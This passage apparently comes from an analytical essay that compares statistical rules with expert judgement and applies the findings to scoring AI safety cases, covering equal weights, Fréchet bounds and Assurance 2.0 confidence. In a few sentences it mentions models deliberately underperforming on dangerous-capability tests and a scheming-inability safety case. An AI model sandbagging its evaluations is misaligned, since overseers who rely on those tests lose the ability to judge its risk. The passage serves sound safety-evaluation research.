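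The example also shows a weakness of the tally. At the lower cut-off, the rule missed fewer than half as many embolisms as the doctors, but the review classed their shares of missed diagnoses as similar because the difference was not statistically significant. With only 61 cases of disease, even a large difference can fall short of significance. The comparison therefore counts towards the doctors' 14, though anyone who thinks a missed embolism is much worse than a scan would count it as a win for the rule.

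There are other reasons to be careful with the contrast. In 33 of the 46 comparisons, the doctors had recorded their observations in a structured way, often on a standard form, before judging. This may have improved their diagnoses, and it means that most of these doctors were not relying on fully unaided expert judgement. The review also included only rules that had been tested on patients from a different time, place or setting than those used to develop them. This test is hard but fair, because anyone who adopts a rule will use it on new cases.

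The studies were often weak. The reviewers judged 27 of the 31 to have a high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects. The most common problem was that the people who established the true diagnosis may already have known what the doctor or the rule had concluded. In most studies where researchers applied the rule to the data afterwards, they may have known the true diagnosis, which would favour the rules. Other flaws may have favoured the doctors. In two studies of ankle injuries, doctors diagnosed or ordered X-rays knowing that an X-ray was planned or available anyway, and they looked more efficient than the rule. But what experts say they would do is evidently a poor guide to what they do when they are responsible for the result. In a randomised trial of the same rule, its use led to X-rays for 79% of patients, compared with 99.6% when emergency doctors decided for themselves.

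Trials that compare care with and without a diagnostic prediction rule measure what the rule changes in practice, which comparisons of accuracy don't measure. *Systematic review of the effects of care provided with and without diagnostic clinical prediction rules* (Sanders, Rathbone and colleagues, 2017) found 27 such trials, covering 14 conditions. Most used a management decision, such as whether to order a test, as their main outcome, and most had a high or uncertain risk of bias on at least half of the points assessed.

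### Do rules win by definition?

Recht accepts Meehl's finding but thinks it should surprise nobody. He argues that statistical rules win "almost by definition" once both sides agree to turn each case into machine-readable data, limit the answer to a few outcomes and score forecasts by their average performance. He calls this metrical determinism, meaning that the method of evaluation determines which procedure is best.

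The argument takes a few steps. Sort the people into groups, so that everyone in a group has identical recorded data. A forecaster who can use only those data must give everyone in a group the same forecast, p. Let q be the fraction of the group for whom the outcome occurs, and let S be the scoring function, which compares a forecast with what happened (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if it did not). The group's average score is then:

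q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0)

The only fact about the group in this formula is q, its rate of outcomes. The best forecast therefore depends only on q and the scoring function, and nothing else about any individual can improve it. One common scoring function is the Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and result, where lower is better. The best forecast under this score is p = q.

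Suppose that 100 prisoners have identical records and 30 of them will reoffend. A rule that gives each a 30% risk has an average Brier score of 0.21. A psychologist instead gives half of them a 10% risk and the other half 50%, on instinct. If the instinct is worthless, each half contains 15 reoffenders and the psychologist's score is 0.25, which is worse. But if the psychologist has noticed something that is not in the records, and there are five reoffenders in the 10% half and 25 in the 50% half, the psychologist's score is 0.17, which is better than the rule's.

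Meehl accepted that a clinician might notice something unusual that a rule had missed, but he wanted such hunches judged by their track record, like any other forecast. If they proved reliable, someone could record the relevant fact and add it to the rule.

Recht's argument shows why an expert who has only the same data cannot, on average, predict better than the best possible rule, and why any variation in an expert's forecasts within a group lowers their score. It doesn't show that the rules people actually build come close to the best one, which uses the true rates for future cases that nobody knows in advance. Burgess's 21 factors, each scored 0 or 1, allow more than two million different records, and he had 1,000 men. Almost every group would have been empty or contained one person, so he could not have looked up its rate of violations. He added up points instead, and how well this worked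 is an empirical finding.

How far experts fall short of the best rule is also an empirical question. The argument would hold equally well if experts nearly always tied with the best rule or if they did no better than chance. It is also compatible with the diagnostic studies, in which doctors who had examined the patient in person often beat rules built elsewhere. Recht himself warns that real rules can have too few useful cues or too many, that they handle missing data badly, and that they become less accurate as populations change. So "almost by definition" is true of an ideal rule but much less true of the rules in the studies.

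The argument's more useful lesson for safety reviews is that accuracy is a poor way to score predictions when the bad outcome is rare. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, point out that if fewer than 5% of arrested people reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time. Similarly, a rule that approved every AI system would have an excellent record until the first catastrophe. A better scoring function weights each type of error by how bad it is. If approving a dangerous system is 99 times as bad as blocking a safe one, the best policy is to block any system with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. A rule and a reviewer could assign a system the same risk and still reach opposite verdicts if they weight the errors differently. This probably explains some of the disagreement between doctors and diagnostic rules.

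### Judges and risk scores

Criminal justice, where Burgess began, remains one of the best-studied areas. Courts in the United States now use risk scores to help decide bail, sentencing and parole. Most of these scores come from traditional statistical formulas with a few inputs, such as age and criminal history, rather than from artificial intelligence.

*Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments...?* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025) pooled 31 studies, containing 45,673 judgements of risk, that directly compared risk assessment tools with unaided judgement. Total scores on the tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than the judgements did. The result held after accounting for risk of bias and was similar across populations and outcome measures. This strongly supports the tools as a whole, but it is weaker support for fixed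 ways of combining evidence, because a tool also specifies which facts to collect and how to score them, and any of these steps might produce the advantage.

Even so, the tools are far from precise. A review of six pretrial tools, cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found that they scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on the area under the curve, where random guessing would score 0.5. This measure is the probability that a tool gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen defendant who went on to reoffend or miss a court date than to a randomly chosen defendant who did not.

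Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report mixed results from direct comparisons between people and algorithms. In laboratory studies, members of the public sometimes match the algorithms and sometimes do worse. Participants in one well-known experiment did fairly well, but they learned after each forecast whether they had been right, which judges seldom do. Participants in similar studies without this feedback were considerably less accurate. Laboratory participants also don't have to deal with the irrelevant detail in real case files.

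Studies of real judges disagree too. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on bail cases and found that judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. In their simulations, following the model could have cut crime by up to 24.7%, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9%. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the Public Safety Assessment, a simpler tool that many American courts use, made more errors than the judges and was harsher than necessary in recommending cash bail. A good forecast also doesn't necessarily change decisions. In the first randomised field trial of such a tool, judges who saw its recommendations had about the same error rates as judges who did not.

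Differences in what each study measured help reconcile Viljoen and colleagues' result with this mixed record. Viljoen and colleagues compared forecasts with other forecasts, whereas studies of court decisions have to infer a judge's prediction from the judge's decision. That inference can be wrong because a judge may jail someone for reasons unrelated to future risk, such as the gravity of the offence. Researchers call this the omitted payoff problem. The same problem would arise if someone inferred a reviewer's estimate of risk from a decision to deploy a model, since that decision also reflects the model's benefits and the competition.

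The other difficulty, known as the selective labels problem, is that nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have reoffended if released. Kleinberg and colleagues could partly get round this because courts assigned cases at random to judges who differed in leniency. Outcomes for defendants released by lenient judges showed what would have happened to similar defendants jailed by stricter ones. AI reviews have no such comparison. If a developer withholds a model because a review found it too dangerous, no other developer releases the same model, so nobody learns whether the review was right.

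### The conditions behind the finding

The studies in this section share several features that an AI safety case lacks, most importantly a long run of similar cases with known outcomes. This difference may not justify relying on reviewers' judgement instead. The argument for doing so is that every frontier model is unique, so statistics cannot apply to it. The psychologist Gordon Allport made a similar argument in 1942. He wrote that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent does not necessarily have an 80% chance of reoffending, because his future depends on his own life and not on population frequencies.

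The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill gave a good answer to the medical version of this argument in 1952. He said that if every patient were unique, doctors would have no basis for treatment either, because their experience also comes from other patients. Similarly, a shortage of comparable safety cases makes it hard to build a statistical rule, but it also deprives reviewers of the feedback they need to learn to judge well. The conditions that a safety case fails to meet therefore weaken the argument for a rule, but they don't give a reason to prefer unaided judgement.

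The table lists the conditions under which rules have usually matched or beaten experts. The last column is about verdicts on severe harm. Narrower forecasts, such as whether a safeguard will withstand next month's red-teaming, come closer to meeting the conditions because the outcome is known soon and the question comes up often.

| Condition | In the studies | In an AI safety case |
|---|---|---|
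| A few outcomes, defined in advance | Parole kept or violated, disease present or absent | Partly met: a developer can define severe harm, but does not always do so |
| Many similar cases | Hundreds or thousands of people | Not met: there are few frontier models, and they differ in abilities and safeguards |
| Known outcomes | Usually available within months or years, except for people who were jailed or rejected | Mostly not met: severe harm is rare, and a withheld model has no outcome |
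| Agreed cues, recorded in the same way each time | Age, criminal record, symptoms, test scores | Partly met: developers repeat some capability tests, but other evidence varies from case to case |
| The same evidence for rule and expert | Often, though some experts knew more than the rule | Not met in current reviews, but a study could arrange it |
| Cues that keep their relation to the outcome | Researchers can check this on new cases | Uncertain: models and deployments change quickly, and there are few outcomes to check against |
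| Performance on average is what matters | Reasonable where errors are frequent and each affects few people | Doubtful: a single error could outweigh many correct verdicts |

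## Why can equal weights match fitted weights and expert weights?

An equal-weight rule as crude as Burgess's can predict well for two reasons. Experts apply their own weights inconsistently, so a consistent rule has an advantage over them even if its weights are no better. Weights fitted to past cases contain errors, and when there are few cases, these errors can reduce accuracy by more than the correct weights would increase it.

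### Judges against random weights

The psychologists Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan published the best-known evidence in 1974. Psychologists already knew that a statistical model of an expert often predicts better than the expert. To build one, a researcher collects the expert's forecasts for many cases and uses regression to find the weights that best reproduce them. The resulting linear rule then replaces the expert.

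Dawes had argued in 1971 that this works because experts follow sound principles erratically. They get tired or bored, or they have just read an unusually strong application, and the model leaves all of that out. Dawes (1972) withdrew this explanation in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, writing "I was wrong". He had asked a research assistant to try random weights, which predicted roughly as well as weights derived from experts.

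Only the size of each weight was random. A person first set the direction of every cue and put the cues on a common scale, as for an equal-weight rule. The computer then drew a number from a normal distribution for each cue and dropped any minus sign. It built 10,000 such rules for each data set, and Dawes and Corrigan averaged the rules' correlations with the criterion (their validities).

They compared these rules with the judges, the models of the judges and an equal-weight rule. They also fitted weights directly to the outcomes, in two ways. For a realistic test, they derived the weights from one sample and applied them to another. For an upper limit, they fitted and tested the weights on the same cases. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, gives these correlations:

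| Outcome | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases | Fitted weights, same cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judges from Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| The same grades, judges from Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
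| Faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given | 0.97 |

In the first study, 29 clinical psychologists predicted the later diagnoses of 861 psychiatric patients from 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. In the next two, 80 students at Illinois and 41 at Oregon predicted the first-year grades of 90 psychology graduate students from ten measures, such as test scores and ratings by other students. The fourth used an admissions committee's ratings and three cues: an entrance exam, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the applicant's college. In the last, a laboratory task, people estimated the value of ellipses from their size, shape and greyness, and learned the right answer after each attempt.

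Equal weights beat both the judges and the models of the judges in every row. However, two of the five rows concern the same 90 students, so the evidence is weaker than five separate samples would provide. The admissions committee's correlation of 0.19 is also based on only 23 of the 111 students, because the committee had changed its rating scale from year to year. In a sample that small, chance can easily move a correlation by 0.2.

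Random weights beat the models of the judges in three rows and lost in two. Dawes claimed in his 1972 talk that random weights did better on average in all the talk's examples, but the talk's table contradicts this. His 1979 description, that the two performed about equally well, is more accurate.

Dawes found little sign that the averages hid a few excellent judges. Five of the 29 clinical psychologists beat the equal-weight rule, and none beat the fitted rule. None of the 80 Illinois students beat the equal-weight rule.

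### Why a model of a judge can beat the judge

Suppose that an expert's forecasts consist of a steady policy plus random variation. If the variation has nothing to do with the outcome, the validity of the forecasts is the validity of the policy multiplied by how closely the expert follows it:

validity of the forecasts = validity of the policy × consistency

The models of the Illinois students' forecasts had an average validity of 0.50. If a student's forecasts correlated 0.66 with such a model, their validity would be 0.33 (0.50 × 0.66), which is the students' actual average. Replacing the student with the model would raise consistency from 0.66 to 1 and validity from 0.33 to 0.50.

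The model beat the judge for all 80 Illinois students, 40 of the 41 Oregon students and 26 of the 29 clinical psychologists. Dawes knew of one published exception, in which Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to pick out the 30 of 60 firms that would go bankrupt within three years. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly and their models 72%, and 77% of the officers beat their models. But this result depended on how the five financial ratios they used were scaled. Some of the ratios had very lopsided distributions, and when Lewis Goldberg rescaled the ratios and rebuilt the models, 72% of the models beat their officers.

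The experts' weights did not clearly beat random weights. This suggests that most of the models' gain came from applying weights consistently and giving each one the correct sign, rather than from the experts' skill in choosing weights.

The exact weights matter little because rules with quite different weights often produce similar scores. If one rule counts cue Y twice as much as cue X and another does the opposite, their scores have a correlation of 0.80 when the cues are uncorrelated, and 0.93 when the cues have a correlation of 0.5. Reversing a cue's direction changes the scores far more than doubling its weight.

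A model of an expert also discards the expert's good departures from their usual policy. A reviewer who downgrades a safety case because of one alarming transcript may be inconsistent or may have seen something that the cues leave out, and the model treats both as noise. The studies above suggest that noise usually outweighs insight when people judge students and patients, but they don't show whether it does in AI reviews.

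It would be hard to estimate reviewers' weights from real reviews, because a model with five cues might need a hundred verdicts from the same reviewer, and METR had published three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports by mid-2026. Reviewers could judge hypothetical safety cases instead. *An Experimental Comparison of Different Approaches to Determining Weights* had people evaluate hypothetical college applicants and derived weights from 10 or 15 of their overall assessments. It compared these weights with equal weights and with weights from more direct methods, such as having people divide 100 points among the cues. Using this approach with safety cases would show what reviewers value, but not whether they are right.

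### Errors in fitted weights

Regression finds the weights that best fit the cases in hand, including any chance patterns in them. With 25 cases, a cue whose true validity is 0.3 will often seem to have a validity of 0.1 or 0.5. If one cue's validity happens to look high in the sample and an equally good cue's looks low, regression gives the first far too much weight, and the rule does worse on new cases. An equal-weight rule avoids this error because its weights don't come from the data.

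Equal weights also lose accuracy if the cues differ in importance, but that loss doesn't depend on the sample, whereas the loss from fitting weights shrinks as cases accumulate. As an invented example, suppose that the true weights of five cues would explain 30% of the variation in an outcome and equal weights would explain 27%. A standard approximation for the accuracy lost by fitting k weights to n cases is the unexplained share of the variation, here 0.70, times k / (n − k − 1).

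| Past cases | Variation that fitted weights account for in new cases | Variation that equal weights account for |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15% | 27% |
| 120 | 27% | 27% |
| 500 | 29% | 27% |

The break-even point here is about 120 cases, or 24 per cue. Dawes's rule of thumb is 15 to 20 cases per cue, and simulations give comparable figures. Ayres (2020), in *A Monte Carlo Analysis of Ordinary Least Squares Versus Equal Weights*, cites one simulation in which fitted weights needed about 120 cases to match equal weights and another in which they needed at least 200 to outperform them. In a third, with samples of 20 cases, equal weights performed best in 16 of 18 simulated populations.

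The results in Dawes's table fit this explanation. Fitted weights predicted clearly better for the psychiatric patients, where there were 78 patients for each cue. Equal weights predicted slightly better for the Illinois grades, where there were nine students for each cue. Widaman and William Revelle report a similar pattern in questionnaire research, where plain sums of people's answers hold up better across independent samples of moderate size than scores with estimated weights.

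Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, went further and tried to prove that equal weights lose almost no accuracy even when the true weights are known. If a cue is standardised and unrelated to the others, a weight that is off by 0.1 leaves an extra 0.1², or 1%, of the variation in the outcome unexplained. Wainer assumed that the true weights of k such cues are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75 and that the rule gives every cue a weight of 0.5. He calculated that the expected loss in explained variation would be less than k/96.

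To average the loss over the interval, the calculation should have divided by the interval's width of 0.5, which doubles the result to k/48. Rozeboom notes that Laughlin published a correction of the theorem in 1978. The assumptions are also difficult to satisfy, because five unrelated cues with weights in that range would on average account for 135% of the variation, which is impossible. Wainer allowed any interval of the same width, so the weights could instead lie between 0 and 0.5. Five cues would then account for about 42% of the variation with their true weights, and equal weights would lose about 10 percentage points of that. This loss is a quarter of the explained variation, which may be tolerable but is more than "almost no loss".

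Wainer recommended equal weights even for large samples. He acknowledged that Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth, whose 1975 paper he built on, did not support equal weights once a large sample shows that the true weights differ. In the psychiatric study, equal weights accounted for about 12% of the variation in diagnoses and fitted weights for 21%, which supports Einhorn and Hogarth's position.

Ayres found in simulations with 150 and 200 cases that fitted weights did relatively better when the cues differed more in validity and when they were more closely correlated with each other. The second result is compatible with the earlier point that weights matter less for correlated cues. Rules that only add their cues tend to agree with each other when the cues are correlated, but the best rule may subtract a cue. For example, if two cues have validities of 0.5 and 0.3 and a correlation of 0.2,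 the best weights account for 29% of the variation and equal weights for 27%. If the correlation is 0.8, the figures are 28% and 18%. In the second case, the best rule subtracts the weaker cue, which cancels out part of what the stronger one measures that is unrelated to the outcome.

Weights can also fall between fitted and equal. A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, suggests using the data to move each weight away from a common value, but only a little unless the evidence is strong. Its author had not tried this particular version. The idea makes sense when there are some past cases but not enough to trust regression alone.

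Severe harm from frontier AI has too few past cases even for this compromise, so the practical options are equal weights and weights that people choose. Equal weights avoid estimation error, but without outcome data nobody can check how much accuracy they lose.

### Averaging the forecasts of different models

The same trade-off arises when combining several models' forecasts of one quantity. Economists have long found that a plain average is hard to beat, even with weights based on each model's past accuracy, and they call this the forecast combination puzzle.

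Part of the explanation is arithmetic. The squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance. Suppose three models forecast a candidate's vote share as 48%, 52% and 56%, and the result is 51%. Their squared errors are 9, 1 and 25, which average 11.7. The average forecast is 52%, with a squared error of 1. By this measure, the average forecast can never do worse than the individual forecasts do on average, but it can do worse than the best one, which is usually known only afterwards.

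Estimation error explains why better weights are hard to find. Suppose two models have unrelated errors that average out to zero, with an error variance of 1.0 for the first and 1.5 for the second. The best weights, 60% and 40%, reduce the variance to 0.60, and a plain average reduces it to 0.625, so the possible gain is tiny. If someone estimates the variances from ten past forecasts by each model, the estimated ratio of the second variance to the first could easily be as low as 0.5 or as high as 4.5, when the true ratio is 1.5. Weights based on those estimates would give variances of 0.78 and 0.72, both worse than the plain average.

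American presidential elections are a good test because there have been few of them. Andreas Graefe took nine established regression models and replaced their fitted weights with equal ones. Across the ten elections from 1976 to 2012, this reduced the models' errors by 4% on average. An equal-weight model that used all the variables from all nine had an error 29% lower than the most accurate original model's. This larger gain came from using more information, not from changing the weights, though ten elections are too few to be sure of its size.

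### When five tests are worth little more than one

The gain from adding cues to a sum depends on how much the cues overlap. Suppose there are k cues, each standardised to have a variance of 1. Their average validity is v, and their average correlation with each other is r.

The covariance of the sum with a standardised criterion is the sum of the k validities, or kv. The variance of the sum consists of k variances of 1 plus a covariance for each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs of different cues, which makes k + k(k − 1)r. A correlation is a covariance divided by both standard deviations, and the criterion's is 1. The validity of the equal-weight sum is therefore:

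R = kv / √(k + k(k − 1)r)

For five cues with v = 0.3 and r = 0.2, this is 1.5 / √9, or 0.50. With r = 0.8, it is 1.5 / √21, or about 0.33. The table gives the results for other numbers of cues.

| Cues, each with validity 0.3 | R if r = 0.2 | R if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Unlimited | 0.67 | 0.34 |

Two fairly distinct tests are more informative than any number of near-duplicates. A reviewer who assumed the five overlapping tests were independent would set r to 0 and calculate a validity of 0.67, twice the true figure. Dividing k by 1 + (k − 1)r gives the number of independent cues that would be equally informative. Five tests with r = 0.8 are as informative as 1.2 independent tests.

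This quantifies a problem that the reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case noticed when they read eleven situational-awareness tests and counted them as only about three. With enough data, someone could also measure the overlap, because r depends only on test scores and not on whether any model later caused harm. The data would have to come from many models of roughly similar ability to the one under review, because almost any two capability tests will be highly correlated across models that range from very weak to very strong.

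Duplicates also shift the weights. If three unrelated cues, A, B and C, each have a validity of 0.3, their sum has a validity of 0.52. If a developer then splits test A into three versions that always give the same score and reports all three, the sum becomes 3A + B + C. A now accounts for 9/11, or 82%, of the variation in the total, and the validity falls to 0.45. The rule still appears to weight every item equally, but the developer has tripled A's weight by reporting it three times.

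One of Dawes's success stories is a mild case of this. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their standard bullet with a hollow-point one, and civil liberties groups objected. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve and had ballistics experts rate the available bullets on three dimensions: stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the three equally. They found a bullet with more stopping power and less risk of injury than the standard one, and the city council accepted it.

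But the ratings for serious injury and for risk to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so equal weights gave harm about twice as much influence as stopping power. The choice of weights probably mattered less than usual here, because all but eight of the bullets were worse than some other bullet on both stopping power and harm, and any sensible weights would have led to one of those eight.

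A reviewer can limit the problem by grouping tests that measure the same thing, averaging the results within each group and adding up the averages. Someone still has to decide which tests belong together, preferably before seeing the results.

### What the method leaves to experts

Dawes and Corrigan wrote that the skill is to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add". Knowing what to look at is harder. In a study by Einhorn, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, scored specific features and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients survived, but a regression on the feature scores did predict survival. The doctors knew what to look for, and the regression depended on their scores.

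Experts must also know the direction of each cue, and that direction must stay the same whatever the values of the other cues. For example, a higher entrance exam score should be a good sign whether an applicant's grades are high or low. Some AI evidence fails this condition. A low score on a test of dangerous capabilities is reassuring if the model tried its best, but not if other evidence suggests that it deliberately underperformed.

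The cues need a common scale as well. Dawes compares an applicant with an exam score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3 to one with 680 and 3.7. Adding the raw numbers would make the grades irrelevant. The usual solution is to express each figure as its distance from the average applicant, in standard deviations. If the standard deviations were 70 points and 0.3 grade points, the first applicant would lead by 1.0 on the exam and trail by 1.3 on grades, so the second would rank higher. Reviewers of AI safety cases have no comparable pool of cases from which to calculate averages and standard deviations. They would have to rate each item on a scale such as 0 to 10, and those ratings would bring back some of the inconsistency the rule was supposed to remove.

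Finally, the relation to the criterion must be compensatory, meaning that strength on one cue can make up for weakness on another. It need not be exactly additive. The experimenters who valued the ellipses multiplied the three dimensions in pairs and added the products, yet a plain sum of the dimensions had a correlation of 0.97 with the result. Under their formula, a zero on one dimension still left the product of the other two. If they had multiplied all three together, a single zero would have made the value zero, even if the sum was high. An argument that fails if any one of its claims is false is closer to this three-way product.

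Dawes thought equal weights were useful even when nobody can measure the outcome, such as a graduate student's professional fulfilment decades later. He also defended correlation as a measure of success, arguing that most important choices involve picking the best of several options, which requires only a good ranking. An admissions committee with ten places, for example, only needs to find the ten best applicants. A safety reviewer usually must decide whether a single system is safe enough, which requires a cut-off as well as a score. Equal weights don't provide a cut-off, so without a record of past harms, experts would have to choose that too.

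## Can the evidence in a safety case be averaged?

Averaging works when several items of evidence measure the same thing. If three red teams attack one filter and rate its strength at 6, 7 and 8 out of 10, each rating contains some error, and the errors partly cancel in the average of 7. But when several different things must all be true, an average can hide the failure of one of them. A car with perfect steering and no brakes would get a moderate average score, yet it is unsafe. A safety case usually has several tests behind each sub-claim and several sub-claims behind its conclusion, so a reviewer needs to know where in the argument an average makes sense.

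### The five sub-claims

The reviewer in the invented example gave five sub-claims probabilities of 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.75 and 0.30. Suppose the developer's argument needs all five to be true.

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean of the five probabilities | 0.63 |
| Probability that all five hold, if they are independent | 0.076 |
| Highest possible probability that all five hold | 0.30 |
| Lowest possible probability that all five hold | 0 |

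The last two rows give the Fréchet bounds, which are the highest and lowest possible probabilities that all five sub-claims hold, assuming nothing about how they depend on each other. The upper bound is 0.30 because all five can't be more likely to hold than the least likely one, which is that the test setting matches deployment. The lower bound is 0 because the probabilities that each sub-claim is false add up to 1.85. Since that total is at least 1, it could be that at least one sub-claim is false in every possible case.

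The mean is more than twice the ceiling. A reviewer who reports 0.63 as the probability that all five sub-claims hold has made an arithmetic error, whatever the system is like. The mean is also a poor guide to what the developer should work on next. If the developer proved that the dangerous capability was absent, the mean would rise from 0.63 to 0.67, but the ceiling would stay at 0.30. If better tests raised the probability for the test setting from 0.30 to 0.60, the mean would rise only to 0.69, but the ceiling and the product would both double.

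The ceiling applies to the argument, not the system. A system with poor monitoring may still be harmless because it never attempts anything dangerous. If the argument is valid, the probability that the system is safe is at least the probability that all five sub-claims hold, and it could be much higher. So 0.63 might be a fair estimate of safety, but the argument would not justify it.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a formula that allows for the argument being wrong:

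risk = P × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is wrong)

Here P is the reviewer's confidence in the argument. Suppose P is 95%, and the chance of severe harm is 0.1% if the argument is right and 10% if it is wrong. The overall risk is then about 0.6%, and more than four-fifths of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. The 10% estimate has to come from outside the argument, such as from general experience with similar systems.

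### Product and sum of doubts

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, the method that Barrett and colleagues used. Their manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), describes confidence as a "weakest link" phenomenon and offers two ways to calculate it. If the sub-claims are independent, the reviewer multiplies their probabilities. Otherwise, they can add up the doubts about each sub-claim and subtract the total from 1, which gives the lower Fréchet bound. For ratings in words, the manifesto suggests that the product of 15 to 25 "highs" might be a "medium". This would be about right if "high" meant 97%, since 0.97 to the power of 20 is 0.54.

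Barrett and colleagues applied both methods to their safety case fragment, which argues that a developer could take its AI offline within seven days of a new type of cyberattack. The fragment has seven components: three sub-claims with their evidence, a side-claim for each, and another side-claim that links the three sub-claims. With made-up probabilities for the components, the product method gave a confidence of about 0.2 and the sum of doubts gave zero.

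Barrett and colleagues then asked how sure a reviewer would have to be of each of the seven components to reach 95% confidence overall. If the reviewer has equal confidence p in each, the product method requires p⁷ = 0.95, so p is 99.27%. The sum of doubts allows a total doubt of 5%, or 0.71% per component, so p is 99.29%. They thought it would be extremely difficult to reach 99.3% for any of these claims. The full safety case has many more components, and 95% may not be enough when the possible harm is severe.

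The requirement is so strict mainly because all seven components must hold. The assumption of independence contributes little, since the sum of doubts doesn't rely on it and gives almost the same answer. Barrett and colleagues question that assumption because the same budget and staff might support all three activities, but the doubts would have to overlap heavily to relax the requirement. In the extreme case, where the components could only fail together, 95% confidence in each would be enough.

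Bloomfield and Rushby later returned to this example and concluded that multiplying the probabilities was exactly right. The three sub-claims describe a sequence: staff detect the attack, then revise the safety case, then take the system offline. Each probability already assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, so multiplying them gives the probability that all three succeed. The low result therefore came from the low inputs, not from a faulty formula.

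The product also falls with every added claim that is not certain. A developer who spells out ten assumptions will get a lower score than one who leaves them unstated. In principle, the reviewer can correct for this by giving each step a higher score. If a claim that deserves 0.90 is split into ten independent steps, each should get about 0.99, which keeps the product at about 0.90. In practice, it is hard to tell 0.99 from 0.97, and ten steps at 0.97 give only 0.74. Assurance 2.0 let reviewers adjust the result by hand, which Barrett and colleagues considered ad hoc and subjective.

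By December 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommended either method for general use. They now choose the formula based on how the sub-claims are related. The table shows the results of several of their formulas for three sub-claims with confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80.

| Relation between the sub-claims | Formula | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All must hold, dependence unknown | Sum of doubts | At least 0.55 |
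| All must hold, independent | Product | 0.61 |
| Each covers a separate, equal part of the risk | Mean | 0.85 |
| Each supports the conclusion alone, complete overlap | Highest value | 0.90 |
| Each supports the conclusion alone, independent doubts | Product of doubts, subtracted from 1 | 0.997 |

Every row uses the same three probabilities, so a mistake about the structure of the argument can matter far more than a mistake about any one of them.

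A weighted average is correct if exactly one of the parts will turn out to matter. Suppose a developer will release a system in one of three countries but hasn't decided which. The probability that the system is safe where it is released is then the average for the three countries, weighted by how likely the developer is to choose each. Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend this average for arguments that divide the risk by hazard. In their example, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard, 30% from another and 10% from everything else. The reviewer's confidences are 90%, 95% and 80%, which give a weighted average of 90.5%. But a widely used AI system will meet all its hazards. The probability that it withstands all of them can't be higher than the probability for the weakest part, so it is at most 80%, and the average is too high.

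### Adding an independent argument

Confidence in a claim can rise if more than one argument supports it and each would be enough alone. Barrett and colleagues mention this as a possible way around the 99.3% requirement. If two arguments have independent flaws, the reviewer multiplies the doubts, because the claim lacks support only when both arguments are wrong. Two such arguments that each deserve 91.5% confidence would together give 99.3%, which is more realistic than reaching 99.3% with a single argument.

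Bloomfield and Rushby show that the combined confidence from two arguments depends heavily on how much the doubts they rule out overlap. If each argument alone gives 49% confidence, the two together give 49% if they rule out exactly the same doubts, 74% if they are independent, and 98% if they rule out entirely different doubts.

However, their own method lowers confidence too much when independence is uncertain. In their example, a claim about software has 95% support from testing and 90% from static analysis, which examines the code without running it. Multiplying the doubts (5% × 10%) leaves 0.5%, so the combined support is 99.5%. They then suppose that the reviewer is only 90% sure the two methods are independent, and multiply 99.5% by 90% to get about 89.5%, which is lower than the support from testing alone. But even if the methods overlap completely, the reviewer still has the 95%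 from testing, so a better calculation is 0.90 × 99.5% + 0.10 × 95%, or about 99%.

Google DeepMind's safety case has this either-or structure, arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of two abilities, stealth and situational awareness. A reviewer who was 70% sure that it lacked stealth and 60% sure that it lacked situational awareness could be 88% sure that it lacked at least one, if the doubts were independent. Strong evidence on one ability can therefore legitimately make up for weak evidence on the other. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* lists the either-or argument as a departure from the notation the reviewers used. A more practical concern is that the evidence on both abilities comes from tests of the same model, so both halves of the argument would fail if the model did badly on purpose.

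### Likelihood ratios and shared errors

A likelihood ratio is the probability of a result if a claim is true, divided by the probability of that result if the claim is false. To update on the result, the reviewer multiplies the odds on the claim by this ratio.

Suppose a reviewer thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack a dangerous ability, so the odds are 1 to 1. A model without the ability always fails a certain test, and a model with it fails 30% of the time. If the model fails the test, the likelihood ratio is 1/0.30, or about 3.3, and the probability that it lacks the ability rises from 50% to 77%. If it fails five such tests and their errors are independent, the ratios multiply to about 412 and the probability rises to 99.8%.

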